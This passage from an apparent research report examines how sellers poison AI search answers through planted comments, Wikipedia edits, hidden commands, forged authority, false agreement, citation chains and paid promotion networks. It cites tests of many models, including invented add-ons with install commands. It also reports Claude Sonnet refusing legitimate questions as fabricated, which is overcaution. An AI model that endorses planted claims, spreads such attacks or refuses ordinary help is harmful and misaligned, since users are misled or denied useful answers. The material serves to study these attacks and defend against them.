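
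A short recommendation is harder to catch than a thread like that. Zhang told 404 Media that a moderator can't easily tell a planted restaurant tip from a real one, because the forum exists for recommending restaurants. Reddit says it has spent 20 years detecting manipulated content and inauthentic accounts.

GPT-4o-mini wrote the reports in all of these tests, and newer models may be better at discounting a brand that only one commenter mentions. But a better model can't help a reader much if the planted comment looks like an honest recommendation and the model has no way to check it.

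The commercial products differ greatly in how much they rely on UGC. The Cornell team put the same 176 questions to two commercial research agents and counted their citations:

| | OpenAI Deep Research | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| Model | o4-mini-deep-research | deep-research-pro-preview-12-2025 |
| Citations | 748 | 5,157 |
| Citations of UGC | 3 (0.4%) | 623 (12.1%) |

Based on these figures, OpenAI's agent would seldom cite a planted comment. The comment could still influence a report, because the agent may read pages that it doesn't cite.

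Gemini looks much more exposed. It cited 102 UGC pages for at least two questions each on the same topic, and every topic had at least one such page. It cited one YouTube video about canceling Xfinity for 19 questions. Reddit, where comments are the main content, accounted for 58% of Gemini's UGC citations. YouTube accounted for 32%, but a stranger can only comment on someone else's video, and it is unclear whether Gemini reads those comments.

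A cited page also may not influence the answer. *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines* (Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues, 2025) examined political answers in Japan and the United States and found that AI tools often cited sources that almost anyone can publish on, but tended to reflect them poorly in the answer. Someone who wants a product named in the text may therefore get only a link.

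### Editing Wikipedia

An attacker can rewrite the existing text of a Wikipedia page, including its opening sentence, but can only add a comment to someone else's Reddit thread and hope that it ends up in the snippet.

Wikipedia is a minor target for shopping and service questions. In the Cornell experiment, Wikipedia and the four platforms grouped with it made up less than 2% of the pages each agent retrieved. It matters more for facts about people, places and organizations, and ChatGPT cited it more than any other site in the survey by Liu and colleagues.

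Almost anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles, but the edits are public, and many people and programs watch them. A program called ClueBot NG checks every edit and often reverses vandalism within seconds. Volunteers can semi-protect an article, which limits editing to accounts at least four days old with at least ten edits. The rules are strictest for biographies of living people, where editors must remove unsourced contentious claims immediately.

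The Wikimedia Foundation says editors deal with most vandalism on Wikipedia within ten minutes, according to tbreak's *Google Search told the world Sam Altman had died*. For their work on training data, Carlini and colleagues went through all edits from January 2021 to June 2022 and measured how long it took someone to undo an edit. On the English Wikipedia, about 35% of the undone edits stayed up for more than 30 minutes.

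The 35% figure includes good-faith edits and leaves out false claims that nobody has noticed, so it isn't a survival rate for planted claims. The researchers also assumed that each reversal undid the edit immediately before it, which understates the delay when other edits came in between.

### Hoaxes that lasted

In 2016, Kumar and colleagues studied known Wikipedia hoaxes that were entirely fake articles rather than edits to existing ones. Editors had caught 92% within a day, while one in a hundred lasted more than a year, according to *The role of online attention in the supply of disinformation in Wikipedia* (2023).

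Most hoaxes that survive have few readers. *False Information on Web and Social Media* (2018) reports, from the same study, that hoaxes lasting at least a week had a median of three views a day, compared with 3.5 for similar genuine articles. About 1% had at least 100 views a day. A small readership may matter less to someone targeting AI search, because an AI tool can repeat the claim to people who never open the article. Having fewer readers also means fewer people might spot the hoax.

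These figures probably make Wikipedia's defenses look better than they are, because researchers can only count hoaxes that somebody has found. *Hoaxpedia* (2024), a collection of 311 proven hoax articles, notes that manual quality checks usually have a backlog.

An editor using the name Zhemao went undetected on the Chinese Wikipedia from 2012 to 2022 while writing more than 200 connected articles about invented Russian history, including a silver mine that never existed. The editor posed as a scholar with a doctorate from Moscow and used at least four other accounts to fake support. One article earned "featured" status, the site's mark of quality, and volunteers translated it into English, Arabic and Russian.

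The articles cited sources, but many were obscure, and other editors confirmed that the sources were present without checking what they contained. A Chinese novelist researching a book exposed the hoax after noticing that the Russian articles on the same subjects were much shorter or missing. Volunteers then blocked the accounts and deleted most of the articles within a month.

Zhemao spent almost no money but put in a decade of work, and had nothing to sell. A supplement seller would have a harder time. An article on Ulvexa would need references, and an editor who looked for independent ones would find none. Adding Ulvexa to an existing article on an ingredient would be easier, but it would look like advertising to anyone who checked the link.

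### When a search engine catches a short-lived edit

An edit that lasts only minutes can still reach search users if a search engine copies the page before the edit is reversed. On August 12, 2026, someone changed the English Wikipedia article on OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to claim that he had been assassinated that morning. Google Search then showed users the claim that he had died. A volunteer reversed the edit after 42 minutes, according to *Wikipedia editors save Sam Altman's life* (Kolbe, Bri and colleagues, 2026). Several temporary accounts put the claim back, and Wikipedia semi-protected the page.

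Google's copy outlasted the edit, but nobody outside the company knows by how much, because Google, unlike Wikipedia, doesn't publish the time of each change. The false date was gone from Google by 4:19 p.m. Eastern time, when Android Authority published *Google Search corrects results after prematurely declaring OpenAI CEO Sam Altman dead* (2026). That was about ten hours after the first reversal on Wikipedia, so the error lasted at most that much longer on Google.

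Similar errors go back years. In May 2018, someone added "Nazism" to the ideology section of the California Republican Party's article. Poynter (2018) reports that another editor removed it within a minute, but Google still displayed it. Search Engine Roundtable reports that a search for the St. Louis Cardinals showed vandalized text for a few hours during the World Series. Newsweek describes false reports that the rappers Eminem and Bia had died.

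We know about all of these cases because someone noticed them, so we can't use them to estimate what share of short-lived edits gets through. Google told Poynter that its systems catch vandalism before it affects search results but that errors occasionally get past them.

The Altman and California cases, at least, involved Google's Knowledge Panel, the box of basic facts beside the search results, rather than an answer written by a language model. Google fills the panel automatically from Wikipedia and other sources. Onyx Digital found no evidence that a language model repeated the claim about Altman after Wikipedia had corrected it. But an AI tool that reads a stored copy of a page could repeat a false claim after it has been corrected, and one that fetches the live page would retrieve the claim for as long as it stayed up.

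An attacker therefore faces a trade-off. Search engines probably revisit an article about a famous person within minutes, but so do its many editors. Altman's article had 22 edits on a single day, and an attacker can't expect a false claim to stay on a page edited that often. The claim may last for months in an article that few people read, but a search engine may take longer to pick it up and fewer people will ask about the subject.

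## From being retrieved to being recommended: false agreement and forged authority

An attacker can use a new website, a forum post or a planted comment to get an AI model to read their text, but that doesn't guarantee the endorsement the seller wants. A model that has read the Ulvexa page may still leave the supplement out of its answer, mention it with a warning or advise against it.

### Fake cameras and real ones

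In early experiments at ETH Zurich, the wording of a web page changed which product an AI recommended. In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2025) asked Microsoft's Bing Copilot to choose between real cameras, from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm, and fake ones. The team had invented the fake cameras and put pages for them on its own website. Copilot could recommend more than one camera. It recommended a fake camera 34.0% of the time when the page carried ordinary advertising copy, and 59.4% of the time after the team added text aimed at the AI. The rate for real cameras was 57.9%.

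Most of the added text consisted of commands, sometimes in tiny white letters that a human visitor wouldn't notice. In some cases, though, addressing the chatbot and praising the product was enough.

These rates are now mainly of historical interest, because Microsoft added protections after the team reported the problem in March 2024, and newer models rarely obey commands on web pages. The experiment also didn't test whether Copilot would find the team's website on its own, because the team told it to search there.

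The team also asked Copilot and Perplexity to choose among four competing products and varied how many of the pages contained manipulative text. A seller usually gained by adding such text, but when all four did so, the AI recommended each product less often than when none did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so sellers might keep adding the text even though it hurts all of them. Claude 3 Opus, which the team used through Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything once several pages contained manipulative text.

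A ban on such text would be hard to write because some of it is ordinary marketing. Nestaas and colleagues found that models tend to favor text that echoes the user's question, so a shop that advertises "the best and cheapest smartphones" may do well when someone asks for exactly that. Matching customers' words is also standard SEO advice.

A page also has to beat the other search results. Smirnov (2026), in *Exploring LLM biases to manipulate AI search overview*, trained a small language model to rewrite product snippets so that another model, usually GPT-4.1 nano, would pick them from a list of up to ten. The training failed when the rewriting model was given only its own snippet and worked when it was also given the competing ones. Smirnov concludes that the choice depends on how a snippet compares with the others, not on its quality alone. The successful training setup differed in other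 ways too, so the evidence for this is only suggestive. If Smirnov is right, a page about Ulvexa that gets picked over poor results could still lose to better ones.

### Six kinds of planted evidence

Chen and colleagues tested endorsement more systematically in June 2026 with a framework called SearchGEO. Their 44 questions, including one about supplements for type 2 diabetes, were split equally among health, finance, law and consumer technology. For each question, the team invented something to promote, usually a product or service, and swapped fake pages about it into the search results.

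GPT-5.4 mini judged whether each answer recommended the attacker's target. A recommendation counted even if it came with advice to consult a doctor. Without fake pages, none of the 572 answers recommended the target. The table shows the results with fake pages, averaged over 13 models.

| What the attacker planted | Fake results | Answers that recommended the target |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden commands on a page | 1 | 0.3% |
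| Hidden false evidence on a page | 1 | 2.4% |
| A false claim in the snippet but not on the page | 1 | 1.2% |
| Forged authority | 1 | 14.2% |
| False agreement | 3 | 24.8% |
| Citation chain | 3 | 37.2% |

Forged authority means using invented credentials to make a page look like the work of an institution or an expert. The attacker in this study can't publish on real government or university sites, but anyone can register a domain that sounds like a medical journal.

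To create false agreement, an attacker publishes three pages of different kinds, such as a review, a news article and a forum thread, that recommend the same product without mentioning each other. In a citation chain, a review cites an apparently authoritative source, and a forum post cites both. Other people seem to have checked the original finding, but one person wrote all three pages.

The success rates don't show exactly how much better false agreement works than forged authority, because the attacker had three pages for the first and one for the second.

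Success also depended on the subject of the question. Citation chains succeeded on 66% of consumer technology questions, 42% of legal ones, 23% of health ones and 18% of finance ones. False agreement worked on only 8% of health questions, but these were general questions, for which the models could recommend established treatments. The model has no such alternative when a parent asks about Ulvexa by name, so the low rate may not apply to the Ulvexa seller.

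An attack can also influence an answer without winning a recommendation. The team scored how far each answer moved from a correct reference answer toward the attacker's claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. In 15.0% of the failed citation-chain attacks, the score was at least 0.3 higher than in a run without fake pages. Some of that is probably ordinary variation between runs, since failed attacks with hidden commands produced a shift that large 2.5% of the time. Subtracting that 2.5% leaves roughly one in eight failed citation-chain attacks that still moved the answer noticeably.

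### Differences between models

The overall rate ranged from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash.

| Model | All six attacks | Forged authority | False agreement | Citation chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.8% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 6.4% | 7% | 9% | 23% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 7.2% | 9% | 2% | 30% |
| Grok 4.3 | 7.6% | 7% | 9% | 30% |
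| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.1% | 11% | 9% | 32% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5% | 18% | 27% | 30% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 14.4% | 14% | 30% | 41% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17.4% | 25% | 30% | 46% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1% | 23% | 34% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.2% | 18% | 52% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25.8% | 25% | 46% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 27% | 73% | 66% |

The overall rates understate the risk from a competent attacker, because half of the attacks hardly ever worked on most models. An attacker who used only false agreement would have succeeded on Gemini 3 Flash about three times in four. None of the 264 runs on Claude Sonnet succeeded, so the true success rate of these attacks on that model is probably no more than about 1%.

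Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters most. The type of attack arguably matters just as much, since the averages for different types ranged from 0.3% to 37.2%.

A company's cheaper models usually endorsed the target more often than its more expensive ones. Claude Haiku endorsed it in 12.5% of runs and Claude Sonnet in none, and DeepSeek V4 Flash endorsed it more than twice as often as V4 Pro. The researchers warn that users who choose a cheaper model may be getting a less safe one without knowing it.

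The models that resisted seem to have done so in different ways. Claude Sonnet flagged some results as possibly coordinated and answered from the others. GPT-5.4 mini usually searched only once, and the team suspects that GPT models rely mostly on their training data. More searching doesn't explain the ranking, since Gemini 3 Flash averaged 2.7 searches per question, slightly more than Claude Sonnet's 2.3.

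The table also doesn't rank consumer products, because the team connected each model to their own simple search program. The surrounding software can change the result a lot. When the team ran Gemini 3 Flash inside OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, forged authority succeeded 59% of the time instead of 27%. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, the same change lowered the rate from 23% to 11%. The team didn't identify the cause.

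### Add-ons that don't exist

GPT-5.4 mini's good result didn't carry over to a different kind of question. OpenClaw users can install add-ons, called skills, for tasks such as booking travel or running payroll. Chen and colleagues invented ten skills and planted three sources that agreed about each one. GPT-5.4 mini recommended the invented skill all ten times and gave the exact command to install it, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did.

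The team then compared OpenClaw with two similar systems, using six tasks on each. GPT-5.4 mini accepted 17 of the 18 invented add-ons, and the larger GPT-5.5 accepted 16. A user who ran such a command could install whatever the attacker had published under that name.

This is probably because GPT-5.4 mini's training covered password managers and diabetes treatments well but OpenClaw add-ons poorly, so it relied on the search results for OpenClaw questions. Even hidden text, which had never worked on the model in the main test, succeeded in all four attempts on those questions.

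This matters for Ulvexa, an invented supplement that no model has prior information about. A low rate on questions about familiar products is therefore weak evidence of how a model would handle an invented one. The add-on test covered only a few dozen cases and no health products, so the size of this effect for supplements is unknown.

### The cost of distrust

Claude Sonnet's caution also made it unhelpful when the team asked the ten OpenClaw questions with only real search results. It gave no useful answer to any of them, and in eight cases it rejected OpenClaw or its add-ons as fabricated or unsafe. GPT-5.4 mini gave a reasonable answer to all ten.

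Claude seems to have reacted partly to the stakes. When the team reworded four tasks so that the assistant only had to read information, such as flight prices, Claude stopped rejecting the software, but three-quarters of those answers were still not useful. On 11 other questions, about a rival assistant and ordinary developer tools, Claude didn't wrongly reject anything, so the problem may be specific to OpenClaw.

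Still, any model that is less likely to recommend unfamiliar names will sometimes leave out honest newcomers, because a real start-up with three genuine reviews can look much like Ulvexa with three fake ones.

### Three sources or three copies

To find out why false agreement works, the team varied the number of fake pages shown to Gemini 3 Flash. The model endorsed the target 39% of the time with one page, 55% with two distinct pages and 77% with three. Citation chains followed the same pattern, but repeating a single forged-authority page two or three times made little difference.

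The position of the fake pages in the list had no significant effect either. Three agreeing pages succeeded 77% of the time at either the top or the bottom of the results, and 64% of the time in the middle. An attacker whose pages make the list may therefore gain little by ranking higher, at least with this model and a list of ten.

Adding fake pages also displaces real ones, and that alone could help the attacker. But displacement is probably not the main reason, because the repeated copies took up just as many places without raising the success rate. The comparison is imperfect because the copies were of a different kind of page, and the whole test used one model and 44 questions.

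Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found in *Whose Facts Win?* that repetition does work. They gave 13 openly available models two tables with conflicting facts about an invented person, product or place. Each table named its source, and the model had to pick one version. Most models favored government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media users.

When the researchers showed the social media user's table twice, all 13 models switched from the government's version to the user's. Attributing the two copies to different users had only a slightly larger effect. When a single copy named both users as its source, the models still chose the government's version. So they were responding mainly to the repeated text, not to the number of people who supported it.

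The two results may differ because of the models and the task. Schuster and colleagues used older models, such as Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3, which had to choose immediately without reasoning. Gemini 3 Flash could search again and recommend something else. In both studies, an official-looking source influenced the models, and a second distinct source helped the attacker. Whether plain copies also help probably depends on the model.

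### A hypothetical attacker with three pages

The 77% applies only if all three pages appear in the search results, which the experiment guaranteed. The following hypothetical calculation uses the three success rates for Gemini 3 Flash and adds two invented assumptions: each page has a 30% chance of appearing in the results, and the pages succeed or fail independently.

With one page, the chance of endorsement is 0.30 × 0.39, or about 12%. With three pages, it is the sum of the last column below.

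| Pages that appear | Probability | Endorsement rate in that case | Probability × rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 0% | 0.0% |
| One | 44.1% | 39% | 17.2% |
| Two | 18.9% | 55% | 10.4% |
| Three | 2.7% | 77% | 2.1% |
| Total | 100% | | about 30% |

Most of the improvement comes from having more chances to appear. With three pages, the chance that at least one appears rises from 30% to 66%. If the extra pages added no persuasive power, the endorsement rate would stay at 39% and the overall rate would still be about 26%. False agreement contributes only the remaining four percentage points, because all three pages rarely appear together.

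Independence is also a generous assumption, because one person's pages may use similar domains and wording. In the extreme case, a search engine would show all of them or none, and the chance of endorsement would be 0.30 × 0.77, or 23%.

On a busy topic such as password managers, even 30% is probably far too high for a cheap new page. At 5%, one page would give the attacker about a 2% chance of endorsement, and three pages would give about 6%. All of these figures would be close to zero with Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead of Gemini.

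### Newer models and better fakes

Later models are not clearly safer. In *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in September 2026, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6-sol. The researchers mixed 770 fake pages promoting 154 invented brands into a collection of 72,039 real pages. The models answered 120 questions in Chinese about products and services such as sunscreen, children's shoes, liver supplements and travel agencies.

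Unlike the SearchGEO models, these models had to find the fake pages themselves. The team calculated success rates only from runs in which the model saw an invented brand, so these rates also leave out attempts that failed because the brand never reached the model. Even a weak recommendation, such as "worth considering", counted as a success.

The team presented the same false claim at three levels of sophistication.

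| Model | Bare claim | Claim inside a guide or review | Apparent supporting evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30% | 39% | 52% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 33% | 48% | 47% |
| Kimi K3 | 38% | 32% | 36% |
| Average of all ten models | 43% | 48% | 51% |

The last column covers pages with ratings, test reports, certifications and user feedback that seemed to support one another. Claude became much easier to fool as the evidence improved, while Kimi hardly changed. The percentages are consistent with samples of about 60 runs each, so differences of ten points could be due to chance.

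Claude Opus 4.8's 52% is far above Claude Sonnet 4.6's zero. The counting rules don't explain the gap, since Chen and colleagues also counted hedged recommendations. The products may explain it, because shoppers expect to see unfamiliar brands of sunscreen or children's shoes, and an invented one doesn't stand out the way an invented investment service might. There were also five fake pages per brand, rather than three at most. Whatever the reason, a model's perfect score in one test doesn't mean it will be safe in another.

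The models rarely checked the brands they recommended. In runs where they saw an invented brand, they searched for independent evidence about it and then opened a new page from a genuine source only about 2% of the time. Turning on reasoning before answering lowered Kimi K3's endorsement rate across the three levels from 48% to 38%, and that of the smaller Qwen3.8-27B from 50% to 34%.

Instructions to be cautious lowered endorsement for most models, but they also made all ten models' answers somewhat less useful and increased the amount of text the models processed by about a quarter on average.

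Even a model that can recognize manipulation seldom flags it. An experiment in *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (2026) inserted an invented concept into the material that models used to rank products. When the concept appeared in a search snippet, Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning identified it as manipulation in 6% to 10% of cases, depending on the subject, and GPT-5.4's reasoning never did. The invented concept still influenced the models' rankings.

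Asking a model to review its own answer may not help much. Chen and colleagues had models rate the credibility of their own answers about consumer technology. The models gave answers that endorsed an invented product an average of 0.61 out of 1. GPT-5.4 mini, which was not told about the attack, gave the same answers 0.30.

Checking an answer with another company's model can also fail to catch a false claim if both models read the same pages. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) reports an experiment in which every retrieved document contained false information. Models from three companies agreed almost perfectly, with an agreement score of 0.96, and were wrong 99% of the time. A parent who checks ChatGPT's answer about Ulvexa by asking Gemini may just get another summary of the seller's pages.

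## Paid promotion in AI answers

The seller of Ulvexa can pay a generative engine optimization (GEO) service to write three agreeing pages and find accounts to post them. Many of these services advertise openly.

### How the trade works

Wang Dingtao, who works for a digital-media industry group in Beijing, describes the usual steps of paid promotion in the Chinese newspaper report *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (北京青年报, 2026). The client first chooses which AI tools it wants to appear in. The promotion service then works out what buyers are likely to ask, collects selling points from the client's material and plans articles around them. Most of these articles read as answers to a buyer's question, such as which brand of liver tablets is best.

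The service posts the articles on sites that AI tools already read, either from accounts it controls or by paying a publishing business to post them. When someone asks an AI tool the same question, the tool may retrieve the articles and write a recommendation from them, with no sign that anyone paid for it.

To show that the work is done, the service asks the AI tool the same question before and after. According to Wang, the trade counts it as "basic delivery" if the brand was missing the first time and present the second. This is a low standard, because answers change from run to run. In 29% of cases tested for *GEOHunter*, the study of a Chinese promotion network, the same tool named the client in only one or two of three runs of the same question. A service can often get the screenshot it needs by repeating the question. 古 (2026), in *从9.9投毒到千元承诺包，AI的榜一大哥谁都能当？*, argues that these services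 promise a certain result when they are selling only an unproven chance of one.

Small and new brands are among the most eager customers, Wang says, because they can't afford major advertising and AI tools rarely mention them unprompted. Makers of health products, cosmetics and physiotherapy devices also buy, because they have high margins and loose industry standards.

### Prices

Between January 2025 and March 2026, Liu and colleagues surveyed 13 GEO providers, eight Chinese and five serving the English-language market. Chinese journalists have collected other prices. China Media Project (2026) gives subscription prices on the shopping sites Taobao and JD.com, and 宋 and 王 (2026), in *生成式引擎优化（GEO）是什么？*, give the price of a single low-quality article.

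| What the client buys | Advertised price |
|---|---|
| One low-quality article on a minor site or account | Between 10 and 100 yuan (about $1.50 to $15) |
| Three months of GEO service on a Chinese shopping site | $520 to $4,765 |
| Cheapest plan from a Chinese provider | $280 a year to $1,130 a month |
| Cheapest plan from an English-language provider | $29 to $2,500 a month |

Most of the 13 providers' plans include monitoring what AI tools say about a client and writing or rewriting content, while fewer include posting it across public platforms. In Liu's table, only Chinese providers offer to post content. But Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe four Western companies they studied as also distributing content on outside sites such as Reddit, so the two markets may differ less than the table suggests.

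iiMedia Research estimated that China's GEO industry was worth almost 35 billion yuan ($5.1 billion) in 2025, 67% more than the year before, according to The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026). The estimate covers all GEO, including honest work.

### A $14 purchase

Liu and colleagues bought the cheapest option from one Chinese vendor. They posed as scientists who wanted more attention for a recent paper on "PedoSAT", an imaging method they had made up. None of the ten AI tools or three search engines they checked beforehand had anything on PedoSAT. They put invented abbreviations and measurements in the material they gave the vendor, as markers.

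They paid $14 at 6:16 p.m. By 6:44 the vendor had published 13 posts on five sites, including five on Sohu and four on Toutiao. At 7:44 Doubao cited one of the Sohu posts, and its answer contained the markers.

Each post cost about $1.08. The accounts had already posted about unrelated businesses. Because Toutiao doesn't let accounts with few followers post, the $14 probably also paid for access that a beginner would need months to earn. But the client doesn't control the accounts, so the researchers had to ask the vendor and the sites to remove the posts.

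The purchase shows that the whole chain can work, from payment to a live answer. Chance is a very unlikely explanation because nobody else was using the markers. But one success in one attempt gives almost no information about how often the chain works, since it is statistically compatible with any success rate from about 3% to 100%. The topic was also a data void, and an answer about PedoSAT that repeats the vendor's text is only a mention, not a recommendation of a product over its rivals.

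### A wristband on national television

On March 15, 2026, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV showed a similar trick in its annual consumer-rights program. According to the text of the report in 环球网's *AI大模型遭“投毒”?*, an industry insider bought GEO software on a shopping site and invented a smart wristband called the Apollo-9, with "quantum-entanglement" sensors and "black hole-level" battery life. The software wrote more than ten articles and posted two of them through accounts the insider had set up. Two hours later, an AI model relied on one of the two articles to answer a question about the Apollo-9. It repeated the invented features and said that the wristband suited older users.

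The insider then had the software publish 11 articles over three days: eight "expert reviews", two "industry rankings" and one "user review". This time the question was simply which smart health wristband to buy, and two AI models recommended the Apollo-9 near the top of their lists.

The second result is more worrying than the PedoSAT case because the question didn't name the product, and the product had to compete with plenty of coverage of real wristbands. But the result comes from a television demonstration. CCTV didn't identify the models or say how many it tried, and it had little reason to broadcast a failed attempt.

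The Star reported that some users still got recommendations for the Apollo-9 the day after the broadcast, although most chatbots soon said it wasn't real. As with the BBC's hot-dog hoax, the news coverage may have corrected the answers.

One vendor promised CCTV's reporters a top-three position on any AI platform but said the client would have to keep publishing because the AI models changed every week. The head of the company behind the software said businesses all hoped their competitors wouldn't "poison" AI answers, but did it themselves. This is close to the prisoner's dilemma that Nestaas and colleagues found in their product experiments. The company head also said the technique could be used to smear a rival.

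### Tracing a network from two articles

*GEOHunter*, published in November 2026 by researchers at UCLA and Georgia Tech, goes beyond a single test purchase and describes a paid-promotion business after years of orders.

The team ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a GEO vendor. One appeared on Bilibili, a Chinese video site that also carries articles, and the other on 360kuai, a publishing platform. The two accounts that posted them were the only ones the team knew for certain to be publishing paid articles, and the search started from them.

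Every paid article has to name its client, so the team collected client names from the two accounts' other articles and searched for them on the platforms. They repeated this with the client names in each new account's articles. To avoid including ordinary writers, the team searched only for names that rarely come up in unpaid posts. They counted an account as part of the network if it had published since the start of 2025 and showed at least one of three signs of coordination: it promoted several clients, shared near-identical titles with another account, or wrote about a client within a day of at least two other accounts. On Baijiahao, the search started with client names from Bilibili.

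The team found 3,755 network accounts and analyzed 1,985 of them. Those accounts had published about 733,000 articles, and the team counted 466,357 of these as paid promotion. The rest were mostly reposted news and company announcements, which make an account look like a trade publication.

The count of 466,357 articles is an estimate, because the team saw no payments other than its own. Only 11% of those articles name a known client in the title. The team identified most of the others from typical wording in the title or with a trained classifier. A human checker agreed with the labels on 89% of 153 articles, but agreement was moderate after correcting for chance (0.52 out of 1).

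The evidence that the accounts belong together is also weaker than it first appears. In a check of 72 accounts, 92% of those the rule accepted belonged to the network, but accepting every account would have been right 90% of the time, because 65 of the 72 belonged to it. The rule also accepted five of the seven accounts outside the network. It could merge separate businesses too, because a client that hires two agencies would link their accounts. For these reasons, the true network could be smaller than the team's count. It could also be larger, because the team estimates that its search reached only about two-thirds of the Bilibili accounts it could have found.

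### Ranked lists and accounts without readers

Almost all the promotion is for ordinary products. Among the smaller brands, consumer goods account for 36% of the paid articles, health products for 17%, financial services for 14%, and beauty and education for 13% each. Earlier studies of Chinese search spam mostly found gambling, pornography and counterfeits.

The main format is now the ranked list, usually with the client in first place. Buying guides and rankings grew from 16% of paid articles in 2024 to 57% in 2025 on the core Bilibili accounts, which exclude those that mainly publish carmakers' press releases. Most of the change came from new accounts, while older ones largely kept their previous formats. Chinese AI assistants began to search the web during the same period. Of the list titles from 2026, 63% give a "top" number of products and 51% include the year. One page that an assistant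 cited ranks a brand of the supplement quercetin first for a "lung-clearing effect 87% ahead".

The accounts have hardly any human readers on Bilibili, where their median follower count is 9, compared with 913 for the 11 genuine news outlets that appeared in the same search. One account with a news-style name had published 915 articles for 44 clients and had three followers, yet the AI search tool Metaso cited it in answer to a question about private hospitals. On Baijiahao, however, the median network account has thousands of followers.

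Most of the accounts seem to exist only for this work. On Bilibili, 68% of the core accounts published a paid article as their first post. The network grew mainly by adding accounts, from 349 active in 2024 to 850 in 2025, although these figures exclude accounts that closed before the study.

### Campaigns

Promotion for a client usually comes in campaigns that last for months. A campaign here ends when promotion stops for more than 30 days. Among 111 smaller clients with at least 50 paid articles each, the median length of each client's longest campaign was 196 days.

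The accounts also tend to promote the same client in the same weeks. For the median small client on Bilibili, in 61.5% of the weeks when an account posted about the client, another account did too. When the team randomly shifted each account's schedule in the data, the figure fell to 29.4%. Of the Bilibili articles, 1,394 reappeared on Baijiahao under the same title, about half of them within an hour. The most common template, a top-ten list of anti-wrinkle products, appeared 751 times across 215 accounts.

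The network changed its article titles after the CCTV broadcast, which had used ranked lists as evidence. On the core Bilibili accounts, the share of paid articles with rankings in their titles fell from 50% in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, while the share with titles that ask or answer a buyer's question rose from 14% to 22%. The number of accounts publishing each month didn't fall.

A campaign for a bicycle brand published ranked lists until September, then dropped the format within days. Of its 80 articles that month, 71 took other forms, and many of these warned readers that rankings or AI answers were misleading before giving the brand's "real" position. The change coincided with a government notice about GEO marketing, but the data can't show that the notice caused it. A filter that detects only ranked lists would already miss much of the network's output.

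### How often AI tools cite the network

In October 2026 the team put nine product and service questions to nine AI tools, usually three times each. The tools cited 1,580 different pages that the team could open. The number that came from the network depends on what counts as a link to it.

| Level | What counts | Share of cited pages |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | A network account is the page's author | 4.5% |
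| Extended | As above, plus pages elsewhere with a matching title for the same client or a network account's name in the byline | 7.2% |
| Broad | As above, plus any other page that names the client | 20% |

The strict level misses copies on sites that the team didn't search. The broad level includes genuine reviews and news about the client, so much of the 20% may be unrelated to the network. Removing genuine news outlets and false matches lowers the strict figure to 3.9% and the extended figure to 5.8%.

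These shares apply only to subjects the network targets, because the team based its questions on the titles of paid articles. The share for AI answers in general must be far lower.

The next table shows the citation results for each tool. The last two columns come from a second test of 14 other questions, each about a category in which one client had a long-running campaign. They show how often the answers named that client and how often they named a leading brand in the same category.

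| AI tool | Strict | Extended | Broad | Client named | Leader named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wenxin | 18% | 22% | 38% | 46% | 76% |
| Metaso | 5% | 8% | 25% | – | – |
| Gemini | 2% | 4% | 18% | 64% | 79% |
| ChatGPT | 0% | 0% | 16% | 43% | 62% |
| Yuanbao | 0% | 2% | 15% | 38% | 67% |
| 360 AI Search | 1% | 7% | 15% | 74% | 64% |
| Google AI Mode | 0% | 5% | 13% | 57% | 62% |
| Google AI Overviews | 2% | 3% | 13% | 59% | 71% |
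| DeepSeek | 0% | 2% | 5% | 36% | 64% |

*GEOHunter* reports that all nine tools cite pages attributable to the network. For ChatGPT, this is true only at the broad level, which counts any page that names the client, so the study offers no firm evidence that the network reached ChatGPT. Wenxin is the clearest case, and it gets many of its pages from Baijiahao, its owner's platform.

The ChatGPT and Gemini results also come from old models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash), which the team accessed through search-enabled developer tools. Doubao, China's most popular assistant, isn't in the table because it blocks users outside mainland China.

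### Whether the articles work

Overall, the answers in the second test named the client 52% of the time and the category leader 68% of the time. These figures can't show that the client got its money's worth, although that seems likely for a small brand named about three-quarters as often as the market leader.

The 16-point gap is uncertain because the 334 answers came from only 14 questions, and answers to the same question tend to be similar. After allowing for this, the team could not rule out anything from a 37-point gap in the leader's favor to a 7-point gap in the client's favor.

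The more serious problem is that the team couldn't isolate the effect of the articles, because it knew neither how often the same brands appeared before the campaign nor how often similar small brands appear without one. Some clients also have genuine news coverage and customers who discuss them online. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) found that models' brand recommendations track Google search interest most closely, followed by online conversation. A brand that can pay for months of articles may be popular enough to appear without them.

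Some evidence does suggest an effect. In the first test, answers named the client 59% of the time when at least one cited page mentioned it and 15% of the time otherwise. But the cited pages include genuine ones, and a model that is already likely to recommend a brand may search for pages about it.

However, clients with more paid articles were not named more often, either among the 14 or in a separate test of 40 clients. The client's category mattered much more. Answers named the client at least 79% of the time in five categories, including exam preparation, and at most 17% of the time in four, including cat food. A few articles may be enough, with the rest adding nothing, or the articles may matter less than the vendors claim.

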